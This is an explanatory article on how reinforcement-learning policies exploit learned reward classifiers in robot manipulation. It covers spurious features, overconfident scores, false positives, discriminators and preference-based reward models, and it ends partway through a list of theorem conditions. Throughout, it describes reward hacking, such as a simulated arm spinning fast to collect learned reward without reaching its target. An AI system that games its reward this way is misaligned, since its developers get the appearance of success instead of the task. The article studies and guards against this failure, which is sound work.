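# Reward Classifiers That Policies Exploit: Spurious Features, Overconfidence and False Reward Spikes

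## How a success classifier becomes a reward

A reward classifier, also called a success classifier, is a model trained on labelled examples of success and failure. Its output serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. Roboticists use reward classifiers mainly for tasks that a robot observes through cameras, such as inserting a connector or draping a cloth. A person can easily see whether such a task is finished, but would struggle to write a program that checks it. Every classifier makes some mistakes, and a known weakness of the method is that an agent that trains for hours to raise the classifier's score may learn to trigger those mistakes instead of doing the task.

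### Reinforcement learning on one robot

For example, a robot arm might have to push a plug into a socket while a camera films the scene. Several times a second, the control software reads the *state*, here the current camera image and the gripper's position. The *policy*, usually a neural network, takes the state and outputs an *action*, a small movement of the gripper. Each of these steps also has a *reward*, a number that encodes the task. An *episode* runs from the starting position until the plug is in or time runs out.

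Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected *discounted return*, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Discounting favours whatever brings in reward soonest. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives typical settings for inserting a memory card into a motherboard, which is similar to the plug task: ten steps a second, at most 100 steps per episode, and γ = 0.97. If the only reward is a 1 at the moment of insertion, the return is about 0.40 (0.97³⁰) for an insertion after three seconds and about 0.22 for one after five.

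The robot's experience goes into a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps from which the learning algorithm repeatedly draws batches. The algorithm uses these batches to fit a Q-function, which estimates the expected return from taking a given action in a given state. The target for each estimate is the reward at that step plus the discounted estimate for the next state, so a reward in one state gradually raises the estimates for the states that lead to it. Luo and colleagues keep two buffers, one for 20 to 30 human demonstrations and one for the robot's own attempts, and draw half of every batch from each.

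### Why train a classifier at all

Supplying a reward is hard when the robot's observations are camera images. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) points out that programming a reward means locating the objects in the pixels and then testing a success condition on them. This requires the same perception system that learning directly from images was supposed to make unnecessary. The other option is extra hardware, such as the accelerometers that earlier projects fitted to doors and the thermal cameras they pointed at liquids.

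Sometimes the gripper's position is enough to judge success. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) computed the reward for a circuit-board insertion from that position alone, which is sound as long as the gripper holds the part rigidly. Cloth is not held rigidly, so when Singh and colleagues rewarded a robot for bringing its gripper to the right place above a box, the gripper moved there in a straight line and the cloth did not end up draped.

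Judging an outcome is much easier than programming a test for it. But a single training run on a real robot collects tens of thousands of states, too many for a person to judge, so a classifier trained on a small labelled sample judges them instead. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) showed that examples of the desired end state can be enough, without demonstrations of how to reach it. A classifier can also express goals that no single picture captures. In one of Singh and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to put a book into any free slot on a shelf, and the trained policy usually used the nearest one.

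### From logit to reward

A neural network classifier reduces its input to one number, the *logit* z, which can take any value. The *sigmoid* function converts the logit into a probability of success, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 4 gives 0.98 and a logit of −4 gives 0.02.

For training, a person labels each image y = 1 (success) or y = 0 (failure), and an optimiser adjusts the network to minimise the *cross-entropy loss*, the average over the labelled images of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. If the network outputs p = 0.98 for a success, the loss on that image is 0.02. The same output for a failure gives a loss of 3.9, so training penalises confident mistakes most heavily. However, the loss includes only labelled images, so it cannot directly penalise confident mistakes on any others.

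Researchers commonly turn the classifier's output into a reward in one of three ways: they use the log-probability, the raw probability, or a 0 or 1 according to whether the probability clears a threshold. For three imagined frames from the plug task, the rewards would be:

| Camera frame | Logit | Log-probability | Raw probability | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in the air | −3.9 | −3.9 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
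| Plug resting on the rim of the socket | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| Plug fully inserted | 3.9 | −0.02 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |

The log-probability is the standard form in SERL, and Singh and colleagues use it as well. It is attractive because it often rises smoothly as the robot approaches the goal, which gives the policy some guidance before it first succeeds. The reward changes most when the probability is low. Going from a probability of 0.002 to 0.02 adds 2.3 to the reward, while going from 0.90 to 0.98 adds less than 0.1. Singh and colleagues warn that neural networks tend to switch abruptly from one class to the other, and then most of the guidance disappears.

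Mouliets, Ferrané and Cuayáhuitl (2021), in *Reward-Based Environment States for Robot Manipulation Policy Learning*, used the raw probability as the reward at every step. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to grab and lift a cube, with classifiers that averaged 98% accuracy on test images drawn from a set of 6,400. Total reward was a poor guide to success. Under one learning algorithm, the policy with the highest average reward (2.5) succeeded 80% of the time, while another with an average reward of 1.8 succeeded 97% of the time. This could happen without any classifier error, because a robot that lifts the cube quickly has fewer steps on which to collect reward.

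Thresholding avoids this problem because the reward is 1 on completion and 0 otherwise, and a positive classification usually ends the episode. Developers set the threshold by hand. Hugging Face's LeRobot library defaults to 0.5, while an example configuration in RLinf's *Real-World RL with Franka (Reward Model)*, a guide to training a real robot arm, uses 0.8. Large pretrained reward models can be used the same way, and Hugging Face lets users of one such model choose between a progress score and a thresholded 0 or 1. The choice of threshold can matter a lot. In the middle row of the table, a threshold of 0.5 gives the robot the full reward for leaving the plug on the rim.

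### The SERL and HIL-SERL recipe

SERL is an open-source software package for training real robots. Its successor, HIL-SERL, by Luo, Xu and colleagues, mainly adds a human operator who takes over the controls during training to correct the robot. Both systems train from camera images in minutes or hours. HIL-SERL also comes with an unusually complete account of how to build the success classifier.

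An operator steers the robot through the task by remote control while the software records labelled camera frames. According to HIL-SERL's *Training on Franka Arm Walkthrough*, every frame counts as a failure unless the operator is holding down the space bar, and recording stops after 200 successes by default. For HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues typically gathered 200 success frames and 1,000 failure frames in around five minutes, equivalent to about ten human attempts of ten seconds each. The walkthrough suggests collecting only two to three times as many failures as successes. For the memory card task, it recommends including failures where the insertion stops halfway, the attempt is at the wrong place on the board, or the card is held right beside its slot.

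The network is a ResNet-10 image encoder, pretrained on the ImageNet photograph collection, with a small two-layer network (the head) on top. It trains for only 100 iterations with the cross-entropy loss. The resulting classifiers generally exceed 95% accuracy on evaluation data, with 97% for the memory card and 96% for a USB plug. For one task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, a person judged each episode instead.

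Two hundred success frames from ten attempts means about twenty nearly identical pictures of each insertion, so the classifier was in effect trained on only ten successes. HIL-SERL policies still reached a 100% success rate on every task, most of them within two and a half hours of training. Demonstrations and corrections also acted as a safeguard by steering the robot towards real solutions, and on some tasks the researchers collected extra frames to fix classifier errors they had noticed.

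### Frozen classifiers and discriminators

The HIL-SERL classifier is *frozen*, meaning that nobody updates it once policy training begins. Frozen classifiers have done much worse elsewhere. Singh and colleagues tested one on three real tasks (pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth and shelving a book), and the policies trained with it had a 0% success rate on each. Their own method, which keeps updating the classifier and asks a person for a few dozen extra labels, reached 100% on all three. Classifier errors may not explain the whole gap. In their simulated door-opening and ball-picking tasks, a correct but sparse reward failed about as often as the frozen classifier did, which suggests that some of these policies never succeeded often enough to learn.

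A *discriminator* is a classifier that keeps training alongside the policy. It learns to tell expert or goal examples from the policy's own data, and its output is the reward. The standard example is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, devised for learning from expert demonstrations with no reward signal at all. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes the general procedure as a loop:

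1. The current policy acts, and its experience goes into a replay buffer.
2. The discriminator D trains with a cross-entropy loss to separate that experience from the expert's.
3. The policy trains to increase a reward computed from D, for example −ln(1 − D), where D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert.

As the policy improves, the two sets of data become harder to tell apart, and ideally the discriminator ends up doing no better than chance. The original paper uses the opposite labels. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that Ho and Ermon's discriminator gives high values to the learner, whereas most later code gives them to the expert.

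Unlike a success classifier, a discriminator measures resemblance to the expert, and a robot can fail to resemble the expert for reasons unrelated to the task. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) describes the two methods as having opposite faults. A reward model trained once on labelled data tends to give too much reward in states far from that data. A GAIL discriminator can use something as trivial as a difference in lighting to tell the robot's data from the expert's, and then give low reward whatever the robot does. Retraining does, however, let a discriminator correct a mistake after the policy has found it. SERL can also retrain success classifiers, by adding the states the policy visits to the training set as failures.

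### False positives and false negatives

A *false negative* is a success that the classifier scores as a failure. The plug is in, but the policy gets no reward and the episode continues. This slows learning, and if the classifier regularly misses one kind of insertion, the policy will drift towards other kinds of successful insertion.

A *false positive* is a failure that the classifier scores as a success. It does more harm than a false negative because training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. Each repetition adds another wrongly rewarded step to the replay buffer, and updates to the Q-function pass the value back to earlier states. Discounting can also favour a false positive over a real success if the robot can reach it sooner. With γ = 0.97, a false positive two seconds away has a return of 0.54, against 0.22 for a true insertion that takes five seconds. Where a positive verdict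 ends the episode, the robot also loses its chance to finish the job. Singh and colleagues trace exploitation to false positives rather than false negatives, because training steers the policy towards states with high scores and false negatives have low ones.

Accuracy combines false positives and false negatives, and it is measured on single frames. A thresholded classifier may score 100 frames in one episode, and a single false positive ends the episode with a reward. If 1% of failure frames were false positives and the errors were independent, 63% of episodes that never reached the goal would still end with a reward. Errors on neighbouring frames are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but a small error rate per frame can still lead to rewards for many failed episodes.

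The HIL-SERL walkthrough treats robustness against false positives as important for training a successful policy. It advises watching for them while recording demonstrations. They can already do damage at that stage, because the recording software uses the classifier to decide that a demonstration has succeeded. If the classifier gives a reward for a memory card held in mid-air, the operator should record more failures of that kind. The walkthrough prefers this to changing the threshold. A higher threshold removes some false positives but produces more false negatives.

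### From few examples to exploitation

Suppose the operator of the plug robot records ten insertions in one sitting. In every success frame the gripper is low and its shadow covers the socket, while in nearly all the failure frames the gripper is higher. The shadow then predicts the label almost as well as the plug does, so the classifier may rely on it. The shadow is a *spurious feature*, a property that accompanies success in the training data but doesn't make the task succeed. Later the robot happens to lower the plug just beside the socket, a position missing from the data, and the classifier makes a confident error, outputting 0.98. The gripper casts much the same shadow from the surrounding positions, so together they form a *reward spike*, a reachable region of states where the learned reward is high and the true reward is not. Once the policy has reached that region by chance, ordinary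 training teaches it to return, which is called *exploitation*.

A flaw in the classifier does not always lead to exploitation, because any step in between can fail. A classifier that relies on the shadow does no harm if the robot never reaches a position where the shadow appears without a successful insertion, and a single misclassified frame matters little if the policy cannot reach it reliably.

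"Reward spike" is a descriptive term, not an established one. Singh and colleagues use the term "classifier exploitation", and Xu and Denil call the overestimated rewards "reward delusions". The broader term is "reward hacking", which also covers agents that exploit flaws in hand-written rewards.

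## Spurious features in small sets of successes and failures

The shadow over the plug robot's socket is a spurious feature, and *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) formalizes such features in the usual way. Each image has a label (success or failure) and an attribute (shadow or no shadow) that correlates strongly with the label in the training data but does not cause it. The label and attribute together divide the images into four groups, and a classifier's *worst-group accuracy* is its lowest accuracy on any of them. In the extreme case, the training data lack some groups entirely. The plug robot's data come close to this, because almost no image shows the shadow over the socket with the plug outside it. Without such images, a classifier that relies on the shadow has the same training loss as one that relies on the plug.

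A feature can predict success by coincidence in a small sample. It can also predict success because of confounding, when successes and failures come from different recording conditions, or because it is a real part of the goal but not all of it.

### Agreement by chance

Suppose a network can compute 10,000 yes-or-no features of an image, such as whether one patch of the table is brighter than another, none of them related to the task. Each feature is then like a fair coin flipped once per image. With ten labelled images, the probability that a feature matches every label is 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A feature that is wrong every time is just as useful, because the classifier can invert it, so the probability that a feature separates the successes from the failures perfectly is 2/1,024. Among 10,000 independent features, about 20 would do so, and another 195 or so would misclassify only one image.

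Each additional image halves the expected number of perfect separators. With 40 images, that number is 10,000 × 2/2⁴⁰, or about 2 in 100 million. Getting the expected number below 0.01 takes 21 images for 10,000 features and only 28 for a million.

These numbers are rough because real features are neither independent nor perfectly balanced. The calculation also assumes that each image is an independent sample, which video frames are not. If a loose cable happened to be in view at the end of all ten attempts in a HIL-SERL recording, it would appear in all 200 success frames.

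### Confounding between recording sessions

Adding independent examples quickly removes chance agreement between a feature and the labels, but not confounding. If the operator always records successes in the morning and failures in the afternoon, the sunlight will separate them whether there are 40 images or 40,000. Bumping the camera between sessions or scratching the gripper can have the same effect.

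The HIL-SERL recipe offers some protection against spurious features because each attempt supplies both failure and success frames. The classifier cannot use anything that stays constant during an attempt, such as the weather, to tell them apart. But if an operator later records extra failures one afternoon to fix false positives, this protection may weaken because afternoon light is now correlated with failure.

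Having many examples does little to prevent a classifier from learning spurious features. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a collection of about 45,000 news articles that researchers often use to train fake-news detectors. All the genuine articles come from one news agency and the fake ones from other outlets, so a classifier can do well by recognising the publisher. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Removing the name, the topic labels and the duplicate articles only lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) from 0.994 to 0.981. Deleting the 1,000 most heavily weighted words still left a score of 0.926. The publisher's style affects the whole text, so a developer could not list every feature to remove.

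Verma then tested the classifiers on a separate collection of political claims, where they ranked false claims above true ones barely more often than chance. Those claims are much shorter than news articles, which may explain part of the drop.

The effect of a confounded feature on a policy depends on whether the policy can control it. A robot cannot change the sunlight, so if the classifier relies on sunlight, the scores will be too high or too low whatever the robot does, and the policy learns little from the reward. But the robot can change its gripper height at will, so the policy can exploit a classifier that relies on height.

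### Is "the gripper is near the object" spurious?

A classifier for picking up a mug may score the gripper's nearness to the mug alone as success, because the gripper is at the mug in every success frame and somewhere else in most failure frames. The policy may then learn to hover beside the mug. Unlike a shadow, nearness is relevant to the task, since the robot must reach the mug to lift it.

*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) offers a strict test, under which a non-spurious feature must be a *sufficient* cause of the label. Take a case without the feature, add the feature, and see whether the label changes to success. The probability that it does is the feature's probability of sufficiency. The reverse test, which removes the feature from a success and checks whether it is still a success, gives the probability of *necessity*. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language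 Alike?* (2022) uses both probabilities to sort features:

| Feature in the mug task | Necessity | Sufficiency | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow on the table | Low | Low | Irrelevant |
| Gripper near the mug | High | Low | Necessary but insufficient |
| Gripper holding the mug in the air | High | High | The goal itself |

Nearness is spurious by this test, but the same paper acknowledges that the test may be too strict, because the effect of almost any feature depends on its context. For example, a mug ten centimetres above the table counts as a success if the gripper is holding it, but as a failure if the mug is standing on a box.

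A classifier can learn a spurious rule from a relevant feature. For example, it may treat the gripper being near the mug as enough for success, when it should also require the gripper to be holding the mug. The same mistake can lead to wrong-object failures, in which the robot lifts something other than the mug.

The two kinds of feature need different remedies. The operator can move the lamp or mask the shadow without losing information about the task. Masking the gripper would hide something the classifier needs, so the operator has to record failures in which the gripper is at the mug but not holding it.

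Whether a feature is necessary also depends on what the label describes. The plug robot has to be near the socket to insert the plug, but the plug stays in after the gripper withdraws. If every success frame shows the gripper still in place, the classifier may score a finished insertion as a failure once the robot lets go.

### Model capacity

Most datasets contain a few exceptions to a spurious correlation, such as frames in which the shadow covers the socket while the plug lies beside it. Whether a classifier learns from them to ignore the spurious feature depends partly on its capacity, meaning how complicated a pattern it can fit.

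Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that increasing a network's capacity can raise its worst-group error, which is its error on the group it classifies least accurately. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender, and to tell waterbirds from landbirds in Waterbirds, where most waterbirds appear against water. They gave the rare groups extra weight in training so that every group counted equally. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. The widest networks fitted the training data perfectly and had lower average error, but their worst-group error exceeded 60%.

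Sagawa and colleagues explain this by memorisation. A large network can fit any individual image by its incidental details, so it can reach zero training error with almost any rule by memorising the exceptions. Training tends to favour the solution with the fewest exceptions. Suppose that, in 1,000 images of the plug task, the shadow gives the wrong answer 50 times and the plug, which is partly hidden and hard to see, does so 160 times. Relying on the shadow then requires less memorisation. Extra weight on the 50 exceptions does not help once the network has memorised them, because their loss is already close to zero. A small network cannot memorise them, so the extra weight gives it a high loss if it relies on the shadow. In simulations, larger models did worse only when the exceptions were rare and the spurious feature was at least as informative as the real one.

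Later work shows that increasing model size does not always lower worst-group accuracy. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that larger models did no worse under ordinary training without the extra weights, and larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and a language task. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that, with balanced classes, scaling up pretrained models raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12% when the models fitted the training data perfectly and by up to 40% when they did not.

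Verma's news classifiers showed the opposite pattern. On new topics, a pretrained language model lost 12.9 points of average precision, while a simple linear model lost 5.2. This is probably because Waterbirds contains some exceptions to the spurious correlation that a better model can learn from, while the news collection has almost none, so the better model mainly became better at recognising the publisher.

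Two theoretical results help explain when the problem arises. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies regression on inputs that contain a real feature and a correlated spurious one. With enough examples and no regularisation, linear regression learns on average no spurious correlation, because the examples in which the two features differ show which one matters. A penalty on large weights leads the regression to put some weight on the spurious feature, because sharing weight between correlated features keeps the weights small. Bombari and Mondelli prove that a very wide network with a fixed random first layer behaves like a regression with such a penalty, even if the developer adds none. This penalty is stronger when there are fewer examples.

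They also show that the penalty strength with the lowest test error falls in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature. So a developer who tunes a classifier on held-out images from the same recording sessions may be selecting for some reliance on the shadow.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses how a small network learns a task where the correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, while a third input matches the label in nearly every example. The network learns the third input first, exponentially fast, and then nearly stops making progress on the other two. It slows down because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit is p − y, the predicted probability minus the label. A success image has a gradient of size 0.5 at the start, but only 0.02 once a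 spurious feature such as a shadow has raised its probability to 0.98.

In the proof, accuracy on the exceptions falls towards zero, even when the network has enough data that it would learn the correct rule if the third input were absent. The result requires exceptions to be extremely rare. Preliminary evidence suggests that when they make up a constant share of the data, the network eventually learns the correct rule but doesn't forget the spurious one. A classifier trained on ten insertions is closer to the case where exceptions are extremely rare, and HIL-SERL's 100 training iterations may leave little time to learn a feature that takes longer to pick up.

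### Why a discriminator turns to spurious features

A frozen classifier's spurious features are fixed before the policy starts training, but a discriminator can keep acquiring new ones. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) argue in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* that this becomes more likely as the policy improves.

Suppose the discriminator can separate expert frames from the robot's own either by whether the block is in the air or by an irrelevant background detail that differs between the two sets. At first the robot never lifts the block, so either feature works. Once the block is in the air in 90% of the robot's frames, that feature classifies only 55% of a balanced sample correctly, while the background detail still classifies all of it. Further training therefore shifts the discriminator towards the background. The reward then depends little on lifting, and the policy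 gets worse. This failure differs from exploitation because the robot gets low reward for good behaviour.

Żołna and colleagues tested this on simulated robot arms with 100 human demonstrations per task. They scored each policy by the number of steps, out of 200, during which the task was solved. Their method, TRAIL, makes two additions to GAIL, the standard discriminator method. They also tested GAIL with only one of these additions, stopping episodes early.

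In the first test, the gripper was a different colour in the demonstrations than in the robot's own training. This confound simulates the scratches and wear that a real robot picks up after data collection. GAIL with early stopping got worse at lifting a block, even though the researchers also randomly varied the brightness, colour and framing of the images. TRAIL did better than the human demonstrators.

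The second test added a blue and a green block that had nothing to do with the task, and left the robot's appearance alone:

| Method | Lifting a block | Lifting with two extra blocks |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL with early stopping | about 165 | about 30 |
| TRAIL | about 155 | about 180 |

The discriminator had memorised the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations. It gave those demonstrations scores near 1 but scored 25 new ones below 0.5, as if the robot had produced them. GAIL with early stopping did much better when the robot's training episodes started from block positions copied from the demonstrations. This resembles the chance case, since the positions were random but 100 arrangements were few enough to memorise.

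TRAIL's main addition is a pair of *constraining sets*, one of expert frames and one of robot frames, which differ only in irrelevant ways. Żołna and colleagues used the first ten frames of each episode. Hardly anything has happened by then, so a discriminator that can tell the two sets apart must be using spurious features. The method works as follows:

1. The discriminator D trains to maximise the usual sum, log D for expert frames plus log(1 − D) for robot frames.
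2. The algorithm measures the discriminator's accuracy on the constraining sets.
3. If that accuracy is at least one half, the algorithm subtracts the same sum computed on the constraining sets, which trains the discriminator to stop telling them apart.
4. If the accuracy is below one half, the extra term is zero.

Using anywhere from one to 20 early frames worked well, and so did frames from a robot moving at random.

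Early stopping ends an episode soon after the robot begins to succeed, so that successful frames remain rare in the robot's data and a lifted block still indicates an expert. It restarts the episode when the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten steps in a row. Early stopping alone reached human performance on three simpler tasks. On a harder insertion task, it failed completely, while TRAIL matched the experts.

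Constraining sets did not work alone either. Without the random image changes, TRAIL's score with the extra blocks fell from about 180 to about 10. Early frames also reveal only the spurious features that are visible at the start. They would probably not expose the plug robot's shadow, which reaches the socket as the gripper comes down.

### Rewards learned from preferences

The same problem arises when people compare whole attempts instead of labelling frames. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on pairs of simulated robot trajectories, each with a label for the better one. The model assigns each trajectory a total reward, and the probability that B is better than A is the sigmoid of B's total minus A's. In effect, this is a success classifier for pairs. The researchers generated the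 labels from a known reward function, so they could compare policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true one:

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In Reacher, the task is to move the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target. The policy trained on the learned reward folded the arm and spun it very fast. States with fast joints had slightly higher rewards in the training data, so the reward model gave joint speed a small positive weight. That weight did little harm on ordinary trajectories, but the policy could raise the speed far beyond anything in the training data. The learned reward was 45.0 for spinning and only 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward, even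 though that policy usually reached the target.

Joint speed was one of several *distractor features*, inputs that play no part in the true reward. Performance on Reacher was much better when Tien and colleagues removed all the distractors, and it got worse the more of them they left in. Removing them raised test accuracy only slightly, so a developer checking test accuracy would have had little warning of the problem.

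Larger datasets did not solve the problem. The largest had 52,326 comparisons, but these were all the possible pairs of 324 trajectories. Increasing the number of trajectories from 40 to 324 raised the success rate from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 6% to 60% in Feeding.

A larger model did not reliably help either. In one comparison, the larger of two reward models was closer to the true reward on the training trajectories, but further from it on the states that the policy later visited. This fits the pattern in Verma's news classifiers, where extra capacity improved the fit to the original data but not to new data.

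Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, where a robot brings a spoon to a person's mouth. As with nearness to the mug, the classifier's main error was to misuse a relevant feature, in this case the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front, so the classifier learned to reward movement in that direction instead of a short distance to the mouth. The policy then moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. When the researchers hid the food from the reward model, the policy still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded only 4% of the time.

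One possible remedy is to collect comparisons that separate the real feature from the spurious one. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, propose choosing new comparisons using the model's uncertainty and the transitivity of preferences (if A is better than B and B is better than C, A should be better than C). But when Tien and colleagues retrained their reward model on comparisons that included the policy's latest trajectories, the success rate was still poor after 50 rounds.

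### Penalties for features that vary between settings

Another approach groups the data by setting, such as recording session, and penalises the classifier for relying on features whose link with success changes between settings. The method comes from *invariant risk minimisation*, a general technique for learning from labelled data. For each setting e, it multiplies the classifier's logit by a dummy number w, equal to 1, and measures how the loss Lₑ would change if w changed. Training then minimises the sum over all settings of Lₑ + λ(dLₑ/dw)², where λ sets the penalty's strength.

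Suppose the shadow predicts the label correctly for 95% of the frames in one session and 70% in another session of the same size. A classifier that uses only the shadow will learn a confidence of 82.5%, the average of the two. It is then underconfident in the first session, where dL/dw is −0.19, and overconfident in the second, where it is +0.19, so both sessions add to the penalty. A feature that is equally reliable in both sessions adds nothing to the penalty. But if the shadow predicts success perfectly in every session, its penalty shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes more confident, and the method cannot detect that the shadow is spurious.

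Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, applied this penalty to discriminators. In a simple navigation task, the best of the four penalty strengths they tried usually beat no penalty, but many of the gains were small compared with the variation in scores, and in one configuration all four strengths did worse than no penalty. The gains were clearer in simulated walking and running. With one learning algorithm, the penalty raised a four-legged robot's score from 2,163 to 4,291, about the same as the expert's.

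Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, extended the method to rewards that train new policies from scratch. They argue that pooling demonstrations from several experts can create a spurious correlation. In a small grid world, three groups of experts reached the same goal by different routes, and one group supplied most of the demonstrations. The reward learned without the penalty overfitted this uneven sample, while the reward learned with it covered all the routes. The researchers also trained policies on five simulated robots with altered body masses. Across a wide range of alterations, rewards learned with the penalty produced better policies for three robots and no worse policies for the other two.

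Neither paper tested a success classifier on camera images. To use the method on the plug task, an operator would have to keep each session's recordings separate and move the lamp between sessions, so that the shadow covers the socket during successes in some sessions but not others.

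## Overconfidence far from the training examples

A classifier that relies on the shadow would do less damage if it gave the plug beside the socket a score of 0.6 instead of 0.98, because a real insertion would still score higher. But classifiers trained on few examples tend to make overconfident errors like the 0.98, because ordinary training pushes their scores towards 0 and 1, and unfamiliar states have no labels to correct them.

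### Calibration

A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025, *Beyond Overconfidence*). An *overconfident* classifier has probabilities more extreme than its accuracy warrants. The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. If a classifier labels 100 frames with 90% confidence and 70 of those predictions are correct, the gap for that group is 0.20.

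Being wrong and being overconfident are separate faults. A classifier that outputs 0.17 for every frame in HIL-SERL's typical set of 200 successes and 1,000 failures is almost perfectly calibrated, because a sixth of the frames are successes, but it is useless as a reward. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) ranks other measures above expected calibration error (ECE) for this reason. A classifier that classifies 95% of frames correctly is overconfident if it assigns 99.9% confidence to every prediction.

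Calibration error is also an average over a particular set of inputs. A classifier can have an ECE of zero on the operator's recordings and still give 0.98 to every image of the plug beside the socket, because the recordings contain no such images.

### Why training keeps raising the logits

An example with two labelled frames can show where the excess confidence comes from. Let x be how much darker the socket is than in an average frame. One frame is a failure at x = −1 and the other is a success at x = 1. The classifier has a single weight w, and its logit is wx. The cross-entropy loss on each frame is log(1 + e⁻ʷ).

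| Weight w | Training loss | Score at x = 1 | Score at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.731 | 0.982 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.993 | 0.999999998 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.99995 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

Any positive weight w classifies both frames correctly, and raising w keeps lowering the loss without adding information about the task. The same happens in any network that classifies all its training images correctly, because doubling the weights and bias of its last layer doubles every logit and lowers the loss on every image.

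Data that a classifier can divide perfectly are called *separable*. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) explains that for linear classifiers on separable data, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but cannot reach it with finite weights. Training therefore has no natural stopping point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how the weights grow without limit while their direction settles on the boundary farthest from the nearest examples.

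Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that the direction of the weights settles very slowly. The weights grow slowly too. In the two-frame example, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 needs about 150 steps to reach w = 5 and about 22,000 to reach w = 10. A short training run therefore keeps the logits small, but their final size depends on when the developer stops training.

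No labelled example supports the score at x = 4, where the socket is four times as far from average darkness as in the success frame. The score comes entirely from extending a straight line. The policy that spun the arm in Tien and colleagues' Reacher task exploited a similar extension.

The standard fix is *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by a constant T chosen to minimise the loss on held-out frames. With w = 5, setting T = 5 lowers the score at x = 1 to 0.73, but the score at x = 4 is still 0.98. A more realistic T lowers the scores even less. If 5% of the held-out frames at x = 1 and x = −1 have the opposite label, the best T is about 1.7. The score at x = 1 is then 0.95, which matches the share of positive labels there, but the score at x = 4 is still 0.99999. If the classifier gets every held-out frame right, the best T shrinks towards zero, and scaling makes the classifier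 more confident.

Temperature scaling also leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so a policy that maximises the score would still prefer x = 4. Lowering the score at x = 4 to 0.6 requires a T of about 49, which also lowers the real success's score to 0.525.

Another idea is to give the network a separate confidence output. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) trained a network whose prediction is partly corrected when its confidence c is low, but with a penalty of −log c added to the loss. The loss is lowest if c is low on exactly the images the network would otherwise get wrong. But large networks trained on small datasets soon got every training image right, so there were no errors left to learn the confidence from, and the estimates quickly deteriorated. DeVries and Taylor therefore cropped, flipped and partly masked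 the images to keep some of them difficult. A classifier trained on ten insertions would probably need the same augmentation.

### ReLU networks far from the data

Longer training makes the line steeper, but the network's architecture makes it continue. Most image classifiers are built from *ReLU* units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are linear functions of the input. An input moved outwards in a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on every logit changes at a constant rate.

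Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this to prove that the network's confidence in one of the classes approaches 100%. The theorem has four conditions:

- The network must be piecewise linear. This covers convolutional and residual layers as well as max and average pooling.
- No two classes may have the same slopes in a region. For a classifier with one logit, this means that the logit is not flat there.
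- The result holds for almost every direction, with possible exceptions.
- The inputs must be able to grow without limit.

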